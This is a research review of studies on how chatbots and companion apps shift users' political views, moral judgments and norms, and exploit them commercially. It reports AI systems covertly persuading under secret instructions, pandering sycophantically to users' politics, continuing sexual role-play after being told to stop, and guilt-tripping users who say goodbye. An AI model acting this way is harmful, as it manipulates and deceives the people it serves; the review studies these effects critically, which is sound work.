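*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. On average, the models shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking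 to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

Models persuaded people best when the researchers told them to present many facts and pieces of evidence, rather than tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. The instruction to present many facts also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

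*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The table shows how far each human group moved people's views compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
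| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it could write more. It sent almost 300 words at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It still moved opinion by roughly 10 points, so a chatbot that sends short, chatty messages could also persuade people if it argued a case. Participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate.

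In another experiment, AI increased donations to charity, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was AI's effect on donations.

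These experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot can change minds in a political argument. But the researchers paid people to have the argument, so the experiments can't show how often such arguments happen or how many users would tolerate them.

### Arguments hidden in ordinary conversation

A company could have its chatbot bring up politics in conversations about other subjects instead of arguing openly. News outlets reported that in May 2025, xAI's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics.

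Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

- **Hidden arguments (1,422 people).** The assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.
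- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, and then a chatbot openly argued against their view in the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. Even so, the hidden arguments had very little effect.

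| | Hidden arguments for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

If we picked one person at random from the hidden-argument group and one from the comparison group, the first would be further towards the assistant's side about 51 times in 100. If the first person came from the open-conversation group instead, this would happen about 60 times in 100.

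The effect was small partly because 40% of the hidden-argument group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks it had come up for only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the assistant. Without these additions, fewer people would have seen the arguments.

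We can estimate the effect on those who did meet them by assuming that the secret instruction had no effect on anyone else:

1. The average effect is 60% of the effect on exposed people plus 40% of zero.
2. So 0.034 = 0.60 × the effect on exposed people.
3. The effect on exposed people is 0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057, or about 0.06 SD.

The assumption would fail if the instruction also changed replies that never mentioned basic income, for example by making them gloomier about unemployment. Velez and colleagues do a similar calculation and get 0.068 SD. They divide by 0.51 because they count only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and only people who answered the final survey.

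Either figure is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

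Hearing the arguments more often did not seem to make them more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for them heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views changed no more.

People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers. During the study, however, people used the slanted assistant about as much as the ordinary one, although the researchers were paying them to do so.

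The trial is good evidence that a company could not greatly change its users' opinions with a single secret instruction. It is weaker evidence about a more determined company, which could train the model to persuade or slant its answers on many subjects. Even a very small shift in opinion might decide a close election.

### Slanted answers to political questions

A hidden slant has more influence when users are already discussing the subject. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly gave half of them a more positive account of it. That group's views of social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of this shift remained three weeks later.

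Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, describes a similar experiment by Fisher and colleagues with 299 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers secretly told some chatbots to answer as a radical left-wing Democrat or a conservative. People moved towards the chatbot's side on obscure political topics and when they divided an imaginary city budget. For example, Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety.

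In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about half of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, but it influenced them just as much as it influenced those who didn't. Velez and colleagues suggest that users who notice a slant may leave the product, but noticing it doesn't seem to protect those who stay. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether the changes lasted.

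A chatbot can shift people's political views by changing the emphasis, even if every fact it gives is accurate. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), chatbots gave 336 Americans the same facts about defence spending, framed to favour either cuts or increases. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often by hardening their original position. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they excluded about a third of the people they recruited, mostly for incomplete sessions or surveys.

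### Agreeing with the user's own views

A chatbot can also influence politics without its owner wanting it to. Because of sycophancy, it may give a conservative and a liberal different accounts of the same issue.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Language models played users who had different political views but never stated their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This pandering appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme users, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on their views.

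Other tests also show that the problem is widespread. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models changed their stated positions in response to politically loaded wording, assumptions in the question or a stated ideology. Long conversations may make the problem worse. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which arguing with a model over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking it a direct question.

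Political bias is hard to test in chatbots that adapt their answers to the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six leading models leaned left in standard tests, but their answers shifted when the prompt suggested a different kind of user. Part of the apparent bias may come from the models inferring who is asking and what answer that person expects. A reviewer who tests a chatbot with one neutral prompt could therefore miss the answers a committed partisan would get.

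None of these tests measured how pandering affects real people, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a study by Rathje and colleagues that reports that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

By contrast, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found no sign that chatbots mislead people who use them for research. They randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to look into topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. In another trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no measurable difference.

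The claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search is slightly too strong. Doing the research had an effect of 0.26 in the researchers' statistical model, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. But the interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

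The trial is also a poor test of whether pandering strengthens people's opinions. Luettgau and colleagues recorded a change in "extremism" only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, from agreeing to disagreeing or the reverse. They would have missed a shift from mild to strong agreement, which is the change we would expect from a chatbot that agrees with its user. A person could learn accurate facts from a chatbot and still become more certain of their opinions.

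A slant chosen by a chatbot's owner would push all users the same way and could change an election result. Pandering would instead move users on opposing sides further apart, so a survey could find no change in the average opinion even if millions of users had become more extreme.

### Characters with an ideology

Some characters that users create on Character.AI promote an extreme ideology. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that Jonathan Hall, the UK government's terrorism watchdog, talked to one that its creator had described as a senior commander of the Islamic State group. The character tried to recruit him. Hall did not claim that terrorists were already recruiting people this way.

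Hateful or violent extremist characters seem to be rare. Graphika's *Character Flaws* found no more than 50 on any of the five character platforms searched in January 2025, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. The search used relevant terms, so it may have missed characters with innocuous names. The number of characters also doesn't show how many people talk to them, since one popular character can have millions of conversations.

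Companion apps may endorse extreme views even without such a character. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) sent scripted antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant prompts to ten general assistants and companion chatbots, and rated about 1,800 replies. Most of the high-risk replies came from Arya, the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab, which gave 162 of them in 180 replies. Among mainstream products, about one reply in 30 was high-risk.

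Mainstream companions were riskier than mainstream general assistants because they more often offered uncritical or emotional support. The average risk score for mainstream products rose during conversations, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. High-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. Claude, by contrast, consistently calmed conversations down.

This study is the closest evidence there is on companion apps and politics, and it shows that friendly chatbots can be less resistant to extreme ideas. But Dukić and colleagues tested how chatbots replied to a script, not how the replies affected users. A lonely person who complains about migrants might find a chatbot's sympathy reassuring and become more hostile, or might just feel heard and move on.

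### How often politics comes up

A companion chatbot has little chance to influence a user's politics if they never discuss politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations, mostly with general assistants, from three public collections and found political content in 3.9%. The broad definition included requests for help with government forms. Almost two-thirds of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

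In the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users stated a position in 8.2% of those, or about one in 370 of all conversations. In the same collection, politics came up in 12.4% of conversations with more than ten user messages, compared with 2.6% of those with only one. Companion conversations are often long, so they may contain more politics than the overall figure suggests. Zu also excluded political role-play, which could be common on character apps. None of the collections is a representative sample of users.

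More recent figures are similar. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Many voters may have political conversations with chatbots even if these are a small share of all chatbot conversations. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 UK general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Most respondents who had used one for political information considered it accurate and neutral.

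### What might differ with a companion

Trust is the most obvious reason to expect more influence from a companion. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants did not know their persuaders, and the researchers note that political messages between friends can be unusually effective. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the hidden arguments shifted the views of people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 SD and those of other participants by 0.021 SD. This difference could easily be due to chance, and trust in an assistant after four weeks is very different from love for a companion after two years.

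Memory might also make a companion more persuasive, since it could use what a user has said about their fears and family history to choose arguments. Personalisation only slightly increased persuasion in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which counts against this. But those models had only basic personal details and the user's explanation of their opinion, with no shared history.

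Heavy use could make up for the rarity of political talk. People in the hidden-argument group had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. Someone who talks to a companion ten times a day would have 560 in the same period. If the companion included a hidden argument in 3.4% of conversations, as in the trial, that user would encounter about 19 arguments instead of two. Repetition might also keep an effect from fading, although the trial found no sign that people who encountered more arguments changed their views more.

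An attached user may also be less likely to leave. The commercial risk that Velez and colleagues describe depends on users switching to another product when they notice bias. Switching assistants is easy, but someone who considers a chatbot their partner would have to end the relationship to switch.

People who want comfort or romance from a companion chatbot may be annoyed by political arguments. The fact-heavy style that persuades people best would be especially out of place in an affectionate chat. A companion is therefore probably more likely to agree with its user's politics than to argue against them, so pandering is a more plausible risk than persuasion for most users.

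Researchers could test whether a bond with a chatbot makes people easier to persuade by adapting the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The chatbot would argue a political case at the end, and researchers would measure users' views before and after. They would also need to check whether opinions became more extreme, since the average could stay the same while users moved in opposite directions.

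## Changes in moral judgments and perceived social norms

Critics also fear that companion chatbots will change what people consider right and how they treat each other. This fear combines moral judgments, perceived social norms and behaviour towards others, which can change separately. A moral judgment is a person's own view of right and wrong. A perceived social norm is what the person believes others commonly do or approve of. For example, a married woman may see nothing wrong with having a chatbot boyfriend but believe that most people would disapprove, and treat her husband as before.

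Evidence about people's moral judgments, the norms they perceive or their behavior is weak evidence about the other two, because people often break their own rules and follow norms they privately reject. Most studies measured people's own views, and hardly any measured perceived norms. Most of the experiments below used general-purpose assistants or chatbots that researchers set up. The evidence on companion apps comes from one trial of Replika and from surveys, interviews and chat logs.

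### Whether chatbots come to seem more acceptable

In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships and became more accepting of close relationships with AI. Before the first session and after the last, they rated how comfortable they felt with four statements about what is acceptable. The table gives the average change in points, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

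| It is acceptable for people to... | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| seek advice from AI | +0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| seek emotional support and care from AI | +0.45 | 0.37 to 0.53 |
| have friendships with AI | +0.47 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| share intimate information with AI | +0.74 | 0.66 to 0.83 |

These changes are too large to be due to chance, but the chatbot may not have caused all of them. Every participant used one, so there is no way to know how much the answers would have changed without it. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question. The largest change was in the acceptability of something the researchers had just paid participants to do, and people tend to adjust their opinions to fit their actions. For example, if a comparison group that kept a diary for five days instead had become 0.3 points more accepting of friendships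 with AI, the chatbot's effect would be 0.17 points rather than 0.47.

The comparison between the three versions of the chatbot is sounder because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions ended up less accepting of seeking advice from AI (by 0.22 points) and of seeking care from it (by 0.18 points) than people whose chatbot remembered nothing. People whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile of them were less accepting of seeking advice, by 0.15 points. Personalisation made no significant difference to views on friendship or intimate sharing. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of comparisons. With a strict correction for all eight, only the 0.22-point difference would remain significant. The results therefore give no sign that a more personal chatbot makes close relationships with AI seem more acceptable.

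Akbulut and colleagues call these results changes in norms, but participants reported what they themselves found acceptable. To measure a perceived norm, researchers would need to ask something like "How many people your age would approve of having a chatbot as a friend?" Someone can come to approve of such friendships while still expecting others to laugh at them.

Perceived norms can also change among people who don't use chatbots. A teenager who reads that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion may conclude that having an AI friend is normal, although only 9% in the same survey had used or seen one as a friend.

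### A chatbot told to change moral ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could be used to deliberately change people's moral judgments. The final sample was 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read descriptions of eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each situation was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the situations once more.

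For four of the situations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. For the other four, the control condition, a different chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The table covers the 26 people who had ratings of every kind at all three time points.

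| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. This makes it harder to tell how much the chatbot changed the ratings, even though they moved in the direction it argued for and the control ratings did not move. For example, a student who usually rates a situation at about 6 might give it an 8 on the first day, perhaps because she is in a bad mood. Her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody argues with her.

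The control average of 5.40 doesn't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the average would barely change. The overall index of persuasion has the same problem, because rises and falls cancel out in the control condition, while movement towards the middle counts as positive in the persuasion condition.

Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection and divided the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, but neither group of control ratings had. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect. However, because the control conversations were about something else, it is still unclear whether the chatbot's arguments mattered or whether people moderate their views after thinking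 about a situation for five minutes.

The reply is less convincing about the lasting effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same, and the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, so part of the chatbot's apparent effect had disappeared. The reply doesn't report whether, after two weeks, the persuaded ratings had moved further from their starting point than control ratings that started equally high or low, which would be the decisive test. The abstract also describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

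Participants also rated how severely the person in each situation should be punished, and the effects on these ratings were inconsistent. When both directions of argument were combined, the chatbot had a modest effect at first but no significant effect two weeks later. When it argued for a stricter view, punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 4.25 by the follow-up, although the rise just after the conversation was not significant. When it argued for leniency towards the manager, punishment ratings did not change significantly, even if people judged him a little more leniently.

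Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants were unaware of the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something. The researchers also deliberately chose situations that people rate near the middle of the scale, and opinions about these are probably easier to change than opinions about murder or theft. A better experiment would choose the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of each participant's first rating, and have the control chatbot discuss the same situations without taking a side.

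### Satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could change relationships without changing anyone's moral views, by raising what people expect from a conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in several experiments with GPT-4o, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The researchers made the neutral version by having a second program remove any praise or agreement from the replies. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (by 0.18 SD), and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 SD).

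In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version. This difference of 0.20 SD means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

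The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them. But people in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company becomes less satisfying when a chatbot seems almost as understanding and takes much less effort. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they did not assign the gap at random, so something else may explain both the smaller gap and the lower satisfaction.

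People might also have become less satisfied because the chatbot turned them against the people they complained about. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophancy makes people less willing to repair a conflict, but Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, not a neutral one.

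The trial is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot is slightly worse for social satisfaction than a neutral one. It can't show whether either is worse than no chatbot, because the researchers measured satisfaction between the first and last surveys, and the group without a chatbot answered only those two. For the same reason, the lack of a difference in social time between the two chatbot groups doesn't contradict the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, in which AI use reduced time with others.

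The conversation topics may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because sycophancy was most likely to matter there.

### Abuse, consent and attitudes to women

Many companion apps let users design an obedient partner and insult it without consequences. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) quotes an expert who fears that men who get used to demeaning a virtual girlfriend will treat real women the same way. Kuznetsova notes in a Harvard Kennedy School commentary that the most common AI girlfriends have submissive personalities. Some users share this concern. A 40-year-old woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues expected "really bad cultural effects" from a generation of men getting used to talking to imitations of women this way. Another participant saw rights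 for AI as a way to protect people from "moral degeneration by abusing AI".

There is good evidence that users send companion chatbots abusive and sexual messages and that the chatbots go along with them. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation software to check conversations with these chatbots and found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of them. Users usually introduced this content, and the chatbots responded with similar content. But the software's categories include sexual content as well as harassment, so the figure is not a rate of abuse. The conversations also can't show how the users treated other people.

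Two experiments tested whether the tone of a conversation with a chatbot carries over to later interactions with people. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants either praised ChatGPT or blamed it for poor work, then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in their emails than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38, or about 0.7 SD). Blaming the chatbot may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder.

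In the other experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot and then with a person. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them used more agreeable language with the person. A submissive companion might therefore make its user more agreeable, at least for a few minutes, which is the opposite of what critics fear. Both experiments measured behaviour soon after a single session, when people may still have been in the same mood or using the same phrases. Neither can show whether months of insulting a companion would form a lasting habit.

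No known trial has assigned people to use a submissive companion chatbot and measured their attitudes to women, partners or consent. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a review, describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and based on observational data.

The most relevant survey is *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026), a supervised project at Durham University that covered 401 UK men aged 18 to 25. Men who related to AI more as a friend or companion scored higher on hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women (correlation 0.44), on a sense of entitlement (0.35), and on benevolent sexism, a protective but patronising attitude to women (0.27). Relating to AI in this way was much more strongly correlated with hostile sexism than with loneliness (0.18).

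Arvidsson does not claim that AI made these men sexist, and it is at least as plausible that sexist men are more drawn to AI. PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* describes research in which men with more hostile attitudes to women were more interested in sex with robots. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the robots could not have caused the attitudes. Men who resent women may likewise choose a companion that never disagrees. The Durham survey asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether men with a submissive female companion are more sexist than men who confide in ChatGPT.

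Companions may also lead some users to question traditional roles. In *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI partners, some described using their companions to talk about sexual desires they had long suppressed and to imagine more equal relationships. The study shows what these women valued in their companions, but not how common such experiences are or whether the women's other relationships changed.

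The evidence on consent describes chatbots' behavior. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user whose companion said it would continue a sexual role-play after the user told it to stop. The researchers argue that this could teach teenagers that consent is "negotiable rather than decisive". That is a good reason to fix the product, but nobody measured whether users' views of consent changed. A companion that never refuses anything raises a different concern, because its user gets no practice in accepting refusal.

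Any carry-over should be stronger among people who see their chatbot as humanlike. In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, these people reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the researchers did not assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed. A trial described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* should provide better evidence. The trial, which runs over several months of 2026, is testing whether using chatbots changes how people see others, whether the chatbot's apparent gender affects beliefs about men and women, and whether people become more likely to help or harm each other.

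### Partners, marriage and births

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed young American adults who were dating, engaged or married. They report that 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Half of these users wished their real partner would behave more like the chatbot, and 56% wished their conversations with their partner were more like those with the chatbot. Users also reported less stable relationships and poorer communication.

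Willoughby and colleagues state in a heading of their report that AI companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but their survey can't show this because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the report, people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The two institutes that published the report promote marriage, which is a reason to read its interpretations with care but not to dismiss its figures.

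Most users in the survey felt positive about their use, yet 69% said it was important that their partner did not learn its full extent. Users may approve of their own use but expect disapproval, at least from their partners. If many people hide their use, the public may also underestimate how common AI companions are.

Some commentators blame AI partners for falling marriage and birth rates, but the available data measure intentions rather than actual marriages or births. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 503 Chinese adults with virtual partners, recruited initially among players of romance games. People who felt a strong emotional connection to the character were less interested in marrying, especially men. But those who felt happy and competent in the virtual relationship had more positive views of marriage, and those who felt more immersed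 in it were more likely to endorse traditional marriage norms. The survey was done only once and everyone in it had a virtual partner, so it can't show whether having one makes people more or less likely to marry.

None of these studies counted actual marriages or births. The timing also makes companion chatbots unlikely to be the main cause of declines in either. The number of marriages in China peaked in 2013, the year before Microsoft launched XiaoIce, and the US birth rate has been falling since about 2007. Chatbots might still add to these declines, but to show this, researchers would have to separate their effect from those of housing costs, education, work and other factors.

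### Why trials can miss a change across society

A randomised trial can miss a chatbot's effect on norms, because it compares people who get a chatbot with people who don't, and norms spread between people. Trials of headache pills avoid this problem because one person's pill has no effect on another person's headache. Suppose that 30% of students at a university approve of having an AI partner, and researchers give AI companions to half of the students. The users talk to their friends in the control group, and after a year 45% of both groups approve. The trial would show no effect, even though the chatbots had raised approval by 15 percentage points.

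Recruiting strangers from all over the country avoids this problem, but the trial may then miss changes in perceived norms. A person's idea of what is normal depends on what friends, colleagues and neighbours do. If a trial gives a companion chatbot to one person in a town of 50,000, everyone else behaves as before, so that person has little reason to think the norm has changed. The perceived norm might change only when a large share of the town has companions, and no ordinary trial can reproduce that.

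Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can add up across hundreds of millions of users. More people would be affected, but the typical user would still be only slightly less satisfied. For the effect on each person to grow, people would have to influence one another. Someone who finds friends less satisfying might make less effort with them, leaving those friends less satisfied too. Friends might also push back and cancel out the effect. Trials that measure only the person using the chatbot can't show which of these happens.

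Researchers could better test whether companion chatbots change social norms by randomly assigning whole groups, such as schools or workplaces, to restrict them or not, and then surveying everyone in those groups. If a school's restrictions changed attitudes even among students who had never used a companion chatbot, that would suggest that norms were spreading. Such a trial would need dozens of schools, because students at the same school influence each other and their answers are therefore not fully independent.

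The best available tool for detecting slower changes is a survey that asks a representative sample the same questions every year, covering both what people approve of and what they think others approve of. The survey could not prove that chatbots caused a change, but researchers could use it to check whether attitudes changed sooner in places or age groups that adopted companions earlier. They would need to start the survey before companions become much more common, because people can't reliably recall years later what they used to consider normal.

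## Privacy, spending and commercial exploitation

Companion chatbots can also harm users as customers, by exposing their secrets, taking their money or keeping them talking longer than they want. Companion apps have already leaked intimate conversations, Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's maker, and popular apps have responded to goodbyes with guilt-tripping and pleading. Covert selling, in which a trusted companion recommends a product because an advertiser paid for the recommendation, is so far only a possibility.

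Most of the evidence comes from companion apps. The exceptions are experiments on goodbyes, which used a chatbot that researchers built, and a leak from a general assistant app.

### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In 2025 Character.AI made most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription for features such as voice calls and also sold advertising to brands such as Yelp, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

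These sources of income create different incentives. An app with advertising can show more ads the longer people chat, and target those ads better if it knows users' tastes and worries. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, so the company mainly needs the subscriber to renew, and attachment is a strong reason to renew. An app that sells virtual gifts or photos will probably sell most when the user feels close to the character. Some apps charge for intimacy itself, as Replika has done by reserving romantic relationships for paying subscribers. Companies can also use conversations to train their models, which gives them a reason to have characters ask personal questions and to keep the answers.

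However, long conversations cost the company money, because its computers have to generate every reply. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). A US Justice Department filing put the app's monthly users at 12 million and their average use at two hours a day (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). On these figures, the average user brought in about 44 cents a month and cost about 58 cents in computing. A company in this position gains little when free users chat for longer, and has more reason to turn them into subscribers, show them more ads or find another use for their data.

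### What apps reply when a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average of these five. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The researchers had included it as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate users.

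No real users were leaving, although the abstract describes the messages as "real farewells". In three other collections, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Heavy users would probably see more, since people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

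The test also can't show whether the companies intended these replies. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, but they also list the origin of the behaviour as an open question. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce pleading replies without being instructed to, especially when it plays a possessive character. Still, Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent them.

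To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion-style chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral one or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

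| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
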